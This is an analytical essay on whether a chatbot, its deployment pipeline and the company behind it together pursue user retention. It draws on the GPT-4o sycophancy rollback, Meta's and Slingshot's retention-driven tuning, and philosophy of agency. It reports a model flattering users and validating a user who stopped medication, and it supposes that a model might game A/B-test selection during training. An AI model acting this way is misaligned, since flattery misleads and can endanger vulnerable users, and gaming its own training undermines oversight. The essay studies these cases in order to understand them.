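# Treating an AI model, its deployment pipeline and the company as one goal-directed system

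## How a chatbot comes to be selected for keeping its users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies revise these models often. They train a new version, evaluate it, test it on a fraction of their customers, decide whether to release it to everyone else, and monitor it after release. These steps make up the deployment pipeline.

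Some chatbots bring people back by flattering them, agreeing too readily, or ending answers with an invitation to keep talking. It is hard to say who or what is responsible for this behavior, because the model produced the words, a team chose that version of the model over others, and the company chose the metrics the team used to compare them. One option is to treat the model, the pipeline and the company as a single system and ask whether that system is an agent, meaning something that has the goal of retaining users and acts on it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for agency, but applying any of them requires knowing how a company makes a new version of a chatbot and why that version reaches the public.

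### From a language model to a released product

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), a post explaining a failed update, is the fullest public account of the process at a large company. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or other models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

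A reward signal is any number that stands in for the quality of an answer. OpenAI uses many at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model's behavior, so adding a new signal can change that behavior even if the old ones stay the same.

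OpenAI then runs a finished candidate on fixed sets of test questions and on safety evaluations, and experienced staff talk to it at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". If the candidate looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to one randomly chosen group of users, leaves another group on the current version, and compares what the two groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than the statistical noise must come from the new version.

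What the company measures in that comparison matters a great deal. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as the next day or the next week. Engagement is how much people use the product while they use it, for instance the number of messages they send. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, define two such measures exactly. Their team at Meta put 15 successive versions of a model through this kind of process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For "breadth" they note, for each user and each period of a one-week test, whether the user was active (1) or not (0), and average the results. Despite the name, this is close to a retention measure, since it rises when people turn up more often. For "depth" they add up each user's activity over the week and average it over those users who were active at all. They report the result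 of a test as a lift:

lift (%) = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1)

A team would want both numbers because depth can rise when users leave. Suppose one user sends 2 messages in a week and another sends 10, so depth is 6. If a new version drives the light user away and the heavy user still sends 10, depth rises to 10, although nobody uses the product more. The loss would show up as a fall in breadth.

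Retention and engagement are usually proxy metrics, which a company measures in place of an outcome it cares about. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, openly acknowledge using retention this way. They use next-day retention to guide improvements to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. They would rather improve users' symptoms, but symptom questionnaires burden users, many users never complete them, and the results arrive too late to judge a change made two days earlier, whereas retention is recorded automatically. They defend retention as an adequate proxy because users who engage more with Ash also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. This association among users doesn't show whether a change that makes people return more often also improves their symptoms.

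The last step is the launch decision, in which people weigh the test results, the safety checks and the testers' impressions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI introduced it in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates aimed at its personality and helpfulness. One of them, in April 2025, became the standard example of a company tuning a chatbot to please its users.

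OpenAI says the update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and of fresher data. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

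OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. The new version did well on fixed question sets, and the A/B test suggested that users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's deployment process did not test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related matters such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says it launched the model despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users.

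The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples, several of which are collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the public record by four former US government technologists. In one, the model praised an absurd business idea. In another, it congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published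 the longer post on May 2.

In November 2025 The New York Times published an investigation that drew on OpenAI employees. The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared several candidates for the April update, and a version known internally as HH won because its users returned more often. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and warned that it was too sycophantic. Management put the engagement figures first and approved the release anyway. The March version that OpenAI restored after the rollback also had problems with sycophancy.

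In both accounts, favorable data from users outweighed the unease of people whose job was to judge the model's manner. The accounts differ on what the data measured, which matters for any claim about goals. OpenAI's post describes the A/B measures as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and it refers to users liking the model but never uses the word "retention". In the Times's version, the decisive figure was how often people came back. "Usage patterns" could well include return rates, so the accounts are compatible, but only the Times's version makes the April release a case of selection for retention.

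The other difference is harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. The employees say the team used the word "sycophantic" before the launch. OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and the employees were speaking months after that word had become the common name for the episode, which tends to make people remember a warning as more specific than it was. A dated internal message would settle the question, but none is public. Nobody outside the company has established who approved the release either, since "management" doesn't identify a person. Georgetown Law listed that question as open in July 2025.

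Even on the Times's account, why HH's users came back cannot be determined from the A/B result. The update changed several things at once, so users may have come back for the flattery or for the better memory that came with it. Other causes of the flattery have also been reported. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said publicly that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior.

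### A release test as an optimizer

Suppose a company makes many small updates to a chatbot and releases only those that pass a user retention test. The researcher Daniel Paleka has argued that this procedure optimizes the chatbot for retention, whatever the updates were meant to do. An engineer may want to fix a bug, speed up the software or correct how the model handles some rare request. But changes to a language model have side effects, since even one new line in a system prompt affects how the model processes every conversation. Some side effects will happen to bring users back and others will put them off, and the company releases the updates that bring users back.

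Paleka compares the procedure to evolution and to a basic form of reinforcement learning. If the updates were random, the procedure would be evolution, since the variants that retain users survive and the next round of variants builds on them. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, every attempt gets a reward of either 0 or 1, and the size of the adjustment to the network is proportional to the reward, so the network changes only when an attempt succeeds. A release gate likewise updates the model if a change worked and otherwise leaves it as it is.

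Reinforcement learning and a release gate are similar, but they differ in where the changes to the model come from. In reinforcement learning, a successful answer determines the change, because the software makes that answer more likely. At a release gate, the company tests a change that was produced some other way and either keeps or rejects it.

Paleka grants that greater helpfulness also raises retention, but he worries that helpfulness is hard to improve, while other ways to raise retention are easy. A model can agree with mistaken users, suggest another question after it has fully answered the last one, avoid admitting ignorance so that users don't try a competitor, or encourage people to treat it as a companion.

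He doubted, however, that A/B testing had shaped the behavior of chatbots much so far, because a pass-or-fail test supplies only about one bit of information per update. The true figure is often lower, since a test supplies a full bit only if passing and failing were equally likely beforehand. A test that passes seven updates in eight supplies roughly half a bit each time.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately ran almost exactly the loop that Paleka describes on Slingshot's chatbot, and documented the steps. In each cycle, a group of AI agents read conversations produced under the current system prompt, looked for recurring failures and wrote up to three revised prompts. Clinicians reviewed these, and the company tested those that passed against the current prompt on real users for about 48 hours. It adopted the prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention, or kept the current one if none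 had a gain. An automated check for unsafe or sycophantic answers could rule out a revised prompt regardless of its effect on retention.

Over eight cycles the loop replaced the prompt seven times. The measured gains multiply to 29.4%, but that number is too high, because picking the best of several noisy results tends to pick the luckiest. Zhu and colleagues therefore pulled each result toward the average gain of all 19 candidates, 1.02%, and pulled noisier results more strongly. In the eighth cycle, the measured gain was 6.53%, which is 5.51 points above the average. The correction kept 27% of that difference, giving 1.02 + 0.27 × 5.51, or about 2.5%. After correction, the cumulative gain is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Slingshot kept no group of users on the original prompt throughout, so the total comes from chaining separate short experiments. Still, the interval excludes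 zero, even though only two of the eight cycles were convincing by themselves.

The test supplied very little information. Choosing among three candidates and the old prompt yields at most two bits, so eight cycles yield at most sixteen, and noise reduces that further. The gain was possible because the candidates were far from random. The agents that wrote them had read the conversations and measured which patterns went with the outcome, so most of the information entered through the proposals. Paleka's limit applies to the test, but much more information can shape the chatbot when a company's designers study past results before proposing the next change.

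Training on user signals can carry still more information about users' preferences into the model. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day, and that the company called this "local user preference optimization" internally. If each choice carries even a fraction of a bit, one day of choices carries more information than every launch decision the company has ever made. Thumbs-up ratings are another signal used in this kind of training. In the April episode, user approval could therefore shape the model in detail during training, while the return rate, if the Times is right, determined one coarse choice at the end.

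### Being selected for an effect and aiming at it

A moth's wings match the bark of a tree because birds ate its more visible relatives. The wings have been selected for concealment, but the moth doesn't need to know that birds exist, and its wings would stay the same if every bird vanished tomorrow. A person who wears camouflage to watch deer is aiming at concealment, and will take the jacket off after learning that the deer can see it.

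A thing is selected for an effect if it exists in its present form because earlier versions with that effect were kept. It aims at an effect if it acts as it does because the action would bring the effect about, and would act differently if a different action would bring it about instead. Either can be true without the other, and a retention test by itself establishes only selection.

Slingshot's method changes Ash's system prompt but not the network's weights, so the model has learned nothing about retention from the eight cycles. The excerpts of the resulting prompt that Zhu and colleagues reproduce do not mention retention. They tell the chatbot to let the user decide how deep a conversation goes, to give practical help when someone asks for it, and to drop a subject completely when asked. These instructions are in the prompt because users who talked to a chatbot following them came back,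 but a model that follows them is trying, if it is trying to do anything, to respect the user's wishes.

The same history suggests that selection for retention doesn't have to produce flattery. One of the two convincing gains came from a change labeled "Honest over agreeable". But in the fourth cycle, a candidate prompt that made the chatbot briefer had an acceptable retention result even though 13.78% of its answers were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. The automated check removed that candidate, but OpenAI had no such check in April 2025.

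Slingshot's staff aimed for retention. They chose the metric, gave reasons for choosing it and built a loop around it. The AI agents that drafted the prompts also worked toward a better outcome, at least in the sense that they looked for patterns associated with one. The part of the pipeline that designs and picks prompts was therefore goal-directed, but the chatbot it produced, which talked to the users, shows no sign of sharing that goal.

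Meta's case is more complicated because the training changed the model itself. Nie and colleagues state that their goal is to improve engagement. They cannot train a model on engagement directly, because a week of user behavior does not provide a training signal for each answer, so they use predictions as stand-ins. The main one comes from a second model that predicts which of two answers human annotators would find more engaging. Other models predict whether a user will send another message within ten minutes or press thumbs-up. The team found the thumbs-up predictor unreliable as a direct reward, partly because people tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor comes to favor flattery. They used the predictors of user behavior to choose training examples, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

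The model therefore learned to score well on the stand-ins, and the twelfth version showed that this could differ from raising engagement. The reward model trained on user traffic preferred the twelfth version's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet when Meta tested the new version on real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. A model that aimed at engagement would have had no reason to give it up for a better score. Meta's training also rewarded only the next reply, with the earlier conversation fixed, so a model had little opportunity to learn a plan whose benefit comes the next day. Meta's staff noticed the fall, capped the reward model's preference and went back to raising engagement. Seven of the eight versions they deployed after the public launch showed gains.

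Selection can still produce aims, as evolution gave humans the capacity for them. If a company rewarded a model over many days for whether people returned, it might end up with a model that plans for their return. Paleka also raises the possibility that, because current models know roughly how companies train and release them, a model that expected to be discarded unless it did well in A/B tests might act on that knowledge during training. Nothing in the public record of the GPT-4o episode suggests that this happened.

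### Whose goal is retention?

The facts so far leave five candidate answers, and they are not all exclusive.

Retention could be the model's own goal, meaning that it learned in training to choose answers because they make people return. The sycophancy of April 2025 is weak evidence for this, since a model that had learned only to get a thumbs-up for the current answer would flatter users in the same way.

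The goal of keeping users could belong to the product team, which reads the return rates and picks the version with the better number. The evidence for this is direct at Meta and Slingshot, where people wrote down what they were trying to raise. But if the Times's account of OpenAI is right, one group of employees favored HH for its return rate while another argued against it, so the team had no single goal until someone overruled someone else.

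The goal could also be the company's. A company can measure its success by return rates, hire and promote people by that measure, and keep doing so after everyone on the original team has left. On this view, the employees who pressed for HH were carrying out their employer's goal, much as a bank clerk who refuses a loan applies the bank's policy rather than their own.

A fourth answer is that the goal belongs to a composite agent made up of the model, the pipeline and the company. This is appealing because no single part seems to have everything a goal-directed system needs. The model can affect users but, as far as anyone has shown, does not track whether they return. The A/B test measures whether they return but cannot act on the result, while management can act on it but does not write the replies. Someone might also predict the whole system's behavior well by treating it as a single agent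 that wants to keep its users. According to Daniel Dennett's influential account of the intentional stance, being predictable in this way is most of what it means to have a goal.

The remaining answer is that retention is nobody's goal. Each participant aimed at something more immediate, such as a friendlier tone, a good test result or a launch on schedule, and retention rose because the screening procedure kept whatever changes raised it. This could be true of a company that screens its updates by habit and never discusses why. It fits Meta's characters team poorly, because the team's members named engagement as their goal and changed their methods when a new version failed to produce it.

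## Predicting a company and its model by ascribing a goal to them

Saying that a chatbot company wants to keep its users is partly a prediction about what it will do next. In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if treating something as a rational agent reliably predicts its behavior in many different situations, then it really has the beliefs and desires that make the predictions work. On this theory, nobody has to find anything resembling a wish inside the model or the company. The model, the deployment pipeline and the company together want to retain users if ascribing that desire to them as one system predicts their behavior well enough.

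### Three stances and a lectern

Dennett described three stances for predicting behavior. In the physical stance, a person reasons from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, a person ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as its maker intended. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, that assumption fails, and the clock's behavior can be predicted only from the physical stance.

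Someone using the intentional stance ignores the design as well. They treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expect it to do whatever best serves those wants. For example, a person playing against a chess computer can predict, without having read its program, that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

The predictor assumes the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The predictor can also ascribe false beliefs, but must explain how the system came to hold each one, for example by trusting a normally reliable friend who was mistaken. For desires, the predictor starts with what a thing of that kind ought to want (for people, things such as survival, food and comfort) and adds whatever the system believes to be the best means to those ends.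 The predictor assumes perfect rationality at first and relaxes the assumption where the facts require it.

The resulting predictions are usually coarse. We can't use the stance to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, but it may support a confident forecast that the trader won't buy utilities today. In a chess game, it often narrows a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen sensible ones. It is therefore suited to predicting which of several versions a chatbot company will release or whether the company will keep a feature, but not the wording of a reply.

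Dennett saw that a determined predictor could apply this method to anything, even the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. The prediction is correct but useless, because everyone already knew the lectern wouldn't move, and Dennett had picked the belief and desire to fit. Ascribing beliefs and desires to something counts only if it lets us predict more than we could without them.

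That condition seems to make belief depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer gains nothing by ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, but someone who has never seen inside one might. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this as an objection by imagining beings so intelligent that people would be as transparent to them as thermostats are to engineers. Dennett replied by imagining them as Martians who could forecast the Dow Jones average by tracking particles. They could compute the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would overlook a real pattern unless they saw that other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. In Dennett's view, an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

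### Tollefsen's case for organizations

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen extended this way of thinking to organizations, starting with her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is an intentional agent, with beliefs and desires of its own, if and only if others can interpret it, meaning that they can explain and predict what it does by ascribing rational beliefs and desires to it.
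2. To be open to interpretation, it must have a rational point of view, from which it can check whether its views are true and consistent and decide what to do.
3. Organizations have such a point of view.
4. Ascribing beliefs and desires to organizations on this basis does explain and predict their behavior.

It follows that organizations are intentional agents. The dissertation defends the first premise, drawing on Dennett and on Donald Davidson, who held a related view. Tollefsen's later book, *Groups as Agents*, takes the premise for granted, as Ritchie points out in a 2016 review of the same title and as Tollefsen acknowledges. A reader who thinks that beliefs must be particular internal states of a system, however useful they are to an interpreter, has no reason to accept the rest of the argument.

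The third premise describes something ordinary. At work, employees usually reason from the organization's position rather than their own. For example, a product manager who personally prefers a blunt chatbot can still work out which version best meets the company's launch criteria, and will argue for that version in a meeting.

*Organizations as true believers* (Tollefsen, 2002) supports the fourth premise with two examples. In the first, an observer can explain gunfire during a naval blockade by reading the Navy's published rules of engagement. These express the Navy's point of view and explain why, under certain conditions, it fires at any ship it believes to be hostile. In the second, gas prices rise, and Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that fewer people will buy them. An observer can predict that Ford will offer discounts without knowing anything about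 the people who set its prices. *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (Tollefsen, 2002) argues that social scientists should accept explanations at this level because they capture patterns that descriptions of individuals leave out.

A company could want retention even if most of its employees never think about it. This conflicts with what philosophers call a summative account, on which saying that a company believes something is shorthand for saying that most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a counterexample to that account, in which politicians vote for a ban because their constituents demand it, although none of them personally favors it. People would still say that the group thinks there should be a ban. The article also counts predictive success as some evidence that such statements are more than metaphor,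 but notes that false theories sometimes predict well.

### What the ascription predicts about a chatbot company

Tollefsen wrote about organizations of people, whereas the composite system also contains a neural network. The method is the same for both because it doesn't depend on what the parts are made of.

Under Dennett's rules, a company such as OpenAI would have the desire for retention as a means to something else. A business that sells subscriptions ought to want revenue, and it has good reason to think that revenue depends on people coming back. The belief that flattery raises retention is harder to justify, because the rules permit only what the company's experience has made available. OpenAI's test before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, as The New York Times described it, supports a belief that the new version retained users, but not that flattery was the reason. A predictor can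 still ascribe the belief about flattery as a hypothesis and see what follows:

- If a new feature raises return visits, the company will keep it even when the staff who judge the model's manner dislike it. The prediction fails if their objections regularly stop such features.
- If a version gets more thumbs-up ratings but brings fewer people back, the company will reject it. A company that mainly wanted approval would release it.
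- If a test shows that flattery drives away users in some country or age group, the company will reduce it there without waiting for complaints.
- If a scandal forces the company to remove flattery, other features that bring people back, such as reminders or questions at the end of answers, will become more common.

None of these outcomes would clearly distinguish a desire for retention from a desire for profit, because a company that wants profit will usually want retention too. The two desires would lead to different treatment of free users who cost more to serve than they will ever bring in. A company that wanted retention for its own sake would try to keep them, even though one that wanted only profit would let them leave. Because of this sort of ambiguity, Ritchie objects that two interpreters may read the same group differently and that Tollefsen's theory needs to say whose reading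 counts. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might be about equally good, in which case there is no further fact about which is correct. But he would expect one to win if someone found a situation in which they led to different predictions and one was consistently more accurate.

Situations in which two ascribed goals lead to different predictions are rarer than they seem. Suppose a company makes 100 launch decisions in a year, and in 80 of them the version that the staff prefer also has the better return rate. Someone who assumes that the company follows its staff's taste and someone who assumes that it wants retention will make the same 80 predictions, and perhaps both get 76 right. If the company goes with the return rate in 18 of the other 20 cases, the person who assumed retention predicts 94 decisions correctly and the person who assumed taste predicts 78. The whole difference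 comes from the 20 decisions on which their predictions differed. By the Times's account, OpenAI's April release was a decision of this kind, but a single case can't show that an ascription is reliable.

Ascribing a goal to the company can also become as uninformative as ascribing one to Dennett's lectern. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days. Someone convinced that OpenAI wanted to retain users can explain the withdrawal by adding a belief that the scandal would drive users away. If OpenAI had kept the update, the same person could have left that belief out, so a desire for retention fits any outcome. To avoid this, the predictor has to fix the beliefs beforehand, using the data the company had at the time, and then accept the result.

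The intentional stance is sometimes unnecessary. Slingshot's loop for revising Ash's prompt chose among candidates by a fixed rule based on next-day retention, so anyone who knows the rule and the test results can predict the outcome from the design stance. On Dennett's account, such a loop would have at most the thin sort of belief and desire that a thermostat has. A thermostat's control mechanism could also regulate the water in a tank, so its internal state is about temperature only because someone connected it to a heater. Similarly, Slingshot's loop would select prompts for session length if the staff had it compare that instead of retention.

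Dennett thought that a system's beliefs become more definitely about something as it gains more ways of learning about that thing and acting on it. A chatbot company learns about its users from experiments, surveys, complaints and the press, and it can respond by changing the model, the app, the price or the advertising. The intentional stance is therefore most useful for a whole company facing a decision that its written procedures don't cover, where the design stance can't be used to predict the decision.

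### Predicting the driver and not the car

Some philosophers who doubt that groups have beliefs raise objections to Tollefsen's argument that apply even if Dennett is right about belief in general. One is the Target Challenge, which concerns whose behavior the observer is predicting. A driver can predict that the car ahead will stop at red lights and speed up when the traffic clears. Nobody concludes that the car has beliefs, because these are really predictions about the person driving it. The objectors argue that, in general, if one system is responsible for what another does, then someone who predicts the behavior of the second is really predicting the first. Senior officers are responsible for what the Navy does, and executives for what Ford charges. Tollefsen's examples would then show only that officers and executives have beliefs.

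The objection fits the April release well. If the Times's account is right, an observer who knew that OpenAI's managers had seen the figures and wanted people to come back could have predicted the release without ascribing anything to OpenAI as a whole.

That explanation fits the flattery less well. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no manager decided that ChatGPT should congratulate a user for stopping medication. Managers chose a version of the model, and that version produced the reply. But the managers' desire, combined with a test that keeps whatever raises retention, is enough to explain how a flattering version could reach the public, so this case doesn't require a composite agent either.

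The comparison with a car has a weakness, since a driver is separate from the car while executives are part of the company. If the parts responsible for a whole's behavior always replaced it as the agent, a person's neurons would replace the person. The objectors can answer that executives have beliefs and neurons don't. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) defends this distinction and argues that a person, unlike a group, doesn't contain smaller agents with their own intentions. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter for a company. A car goes somewhere else when a driver with a different destination takes over, and an observer would have to find out whether a company does the same when its executives change.

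According to the Predictive Power Challenge, people do sometimes apply the intentional stance to a company itself, but they gain nothing by it. An observer who knows what Ford's executives want and believe can already predict the discounts, and adding that Ford wants to avoid losses doesn't help predict anything more. Ascribing a goal to Ford would then be no more useful than ascribing one to the lectern. The objectors also doubt that anyone can reliably predict what a group will do without assuming something about its members.

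A natural response is to look for cases where an organization acts against the views of everyone in it. Suppose no officer thinks firing on a certain ship is right, but the rules of engagement call for it and the officers fire. The objectors reply that the officers believe they should follow the rules, which is enough to predict the shot. The same reply applies to a product manager who finds a new version cloying but releases it because the launch criteria favor it.

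This reply works, but it changes what counts as knowing about the members. An observer who knows that the members believe they should follow the launch criteria can't predict anything from that belief without knowing the criteria. The members' personal opinions may not even reveal which group will act. In an example by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company's dress-code and phone-system committees have exactly the same members, all of whom think spandex is inappropriate at the office. The dress-code committee can hold this view while the phone-system committee has no view on spandex. To predict what either committee will do, an observer needs to know its role as well as its members' opinions. The objectors can include roles and rules in their description of the members, but the description then contains most of what Tollefsen means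 by an organization's point of view, and little disagreement remains that could affect a prediction.

### Belief and acceptance

Other philosophers allow that groups have states of mind but deny that they have beliefs. They think a group can only accept a claim, which means adopting it as a basis for action without necessarily being convinced of it. They argue that belief responds only to evidence, while a group may adopt a view because it suits the group's goals. They also argue that nobody can start or stop believing something at will, whereas a committee can change its position by voting.

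Predictive success can't show these philosophers are wrong. If someone who wants to reach the bank turns left at the corner, an onlooker can't tell whether they believe the bank is on the left or are only acting on that assumption. Ford, too, would discount its large vehicles either way. Defenders of Dennett's approach could say that a system predictable from the intentional stance either believes things or accepts them. This would keep the idea that groups have states of mind but give up Tollefsen's conclusion that they have beliefs.

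For retention, it matters little whether a company believes something or only assumes it. Slingshot's staff could use next-day retention as a stand-in for clinical improvement without being certain that the two go together. A company might similarly assume that flattery brings people back when it decides on launches. An observer would predict the same releases whether the company believed this or only assumed it, so it is safer to say that the company acts on the assumption. The objection applies only to the company's belief, not to its desire for retention.

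Evidence from several departments might still show whether a company believes a claim or only accepts it, which a single launch could not. A company that accepts the claim only for launch decisions may ignore it when forecasting revenue or answering a regulator, while a company that believes it would be expected to rely on it in all of these decisions.

### Outsiders and changes of staff

Outsiders can often predict what a company will do without knowing anything about the people in it, which looks like a good reply to the Predictive Power Challenge. In April 2025, someone who knew only that OpenAI depended on returning users, and that one candidate version of its model had brought more of them back, would probably have predicted that OpenAI would release that version. If they had known only that the Model Behavior team objected to it, they would have predicted the opposite.

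But someone who also knew who had the final say could have predicted correctly from the managers' views. The outsider's success may therefore show only that the intentional stance is a convenient shortcut for people without inside information. The objectors would add that the outsider has tacitly assumed that the executives have the usual commercial motives. Dennett would also not accept a defense that rests on the outsider's ignorance, since he rejected the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a better-informed one.

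*Explaining collective agency* (Corver, 2025) accepts that organizations can be agents but rejects treating them as black boxes. It argues that the main evidence for what an organization believes and intends should be what the members involved in its internal processes believe and intend. The GPT-4o episode supports this view. A company would have released the April update whether it wanted users to like its chatbot or to return to it, so outsiders couldn't tell from the release which goal the company had. Only employees' accounts of how managers had compared the candidates made retention the more likely explanation.

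Inside knowledge matters even more when employees have reasons to misreport what they think. Moen gives the example of a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them oppose a policy to cut emissions. Under the party's rules, its position on the policy must follow from its positions on the underlying claims, so to further guard against the policy being adopted, these two vote that greenhouse gases do not cause warming. The party now officially denies something that every member believes and that all the evidence supports. An outsider following Dennett's rules would have ascribed to the party the belief that greenhouse gases do cause warming.

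*Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019) makes the broader claim that people with a stake in an organization's decisions, both inside and outside it, continually distort its beliefs, its intentions and how it carries them out, and that the organization has little ability to hold these to rational standards. In a chatbot company, this would probably distort beliefs about side effects first. Whether a model is too sycophantic is a matter of judgment, and someone eager to launch can describe a clear warning as a vague worry. The rate at which users return is harder to distort because software records it automatically. If managers' bonuses also depend on that rate, their distortions may even make it easier to predict the company's behavior by assuming that it pursues retention, although the company will know less about what it is releasing. But if employees gain mainly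 from launching on schedule, the same distortions will lead the company to release versions that don't improve retention, and the prediction will fail.

A better reply to both challenges is that the pattern may survive changes of staff. Dennett made the same point about the stockbroker, whom another broker could replace without any effect on the market. If a chatbot company replaces its head of product, data scientists and chief executive, and still bases its launches on return rates, then a prediction about the company has held even though predictions about the people who left no longer apply. The objectors can say that the new managers came to want what the old ones wanted. That is likely, but an observer who predicts it before knowing who the new managers will be must be relying on facts about the company, such as its revenue model, its launch criteria and the targets that determine people's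 pay. Ascribing the goal to the company therefore gives information that a list of its current executives does not.

A goal that survives a change of staff isn't enough to show that the company has a desire, because a habit can also outlast the people who started it. A company might keep releasing whichever version has the higher return rate only because an old dashboard puts that number at the top. We can predict this well from the design stance. The case for a desire is stronger if the new staff find different ways to bring people back when the old ones stop working, even when they would personally have preferred a different product.

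The reply fails when the goal depends on one person. If a new head of product could easily stop using return rates, and neither investors nor revenue targets brought them back, then the desire was the predecessor's and the Target Challenge was right about that company. The published accounts of the April release don't rule this out for OpenAI, because they describe return rates gaining importance under one head of ChatGPT, who still held the job when the decision was made. If a successor tried to drop the metric and couldn't, that would be better evidence that the goal is the company's than many more launches under the same management.

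## Which part would change its behaviour if retention worked differently?

If a company wants users to return, we would expect it to change its chatbot when the current version stops bringing them back, whereas a part of the pipeline that only happens to bring them back will carry on as before. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule linking what it observes to what it does) if its actions affected the world differently.

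An observer can take the intentional stance just by watching a system, but the adaptation test requires an experiment, or at least a well-specified thought experiment, in which someone changes the consequences of the system's actions and checks whether its policy changes too.

### Rocks, mice and thermostats

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plug made for the purpose, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price, as long as it found out about the change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a later wording of the definition that includes this condition: agents would adapt "if they were aware" of the different effects. A firm that never finds out will keep charging the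 old price, so the unchanged price isn't evidence about its goals.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, heading left succeeds with probability 0.70, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left.

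An ordinary causal diagram of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each item, which determines how that item depends on the ones before it. The position's mechanism is the chance of slipping, the cheese's is the chance that it is on the right, and the choice's is the mouse's policy. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. An arrow from the chance of slipping to the policy means that the mouse would behave differently if the ice were more or less slippery. Without an agent there are no such arrows. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, changing how Y leads to Z normally makes no difference to how X leads to Y.

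The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn it. If the cheese moves during a single trial, even a mouse that wants it will go the wrong way. The experimenter therefore changes the mechanism for all trials and records the policy once the mouse has stopped learning.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, so they count it as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't one. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates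 them.

### Telling an end from a means

The mouse responds to changes in the ice as well as to changes in the cheese, although it presumably cares only about the cheese. An experimenter can test this by cutting the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, so that the mouse gets cheese with a fixed probability wherever it stands. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

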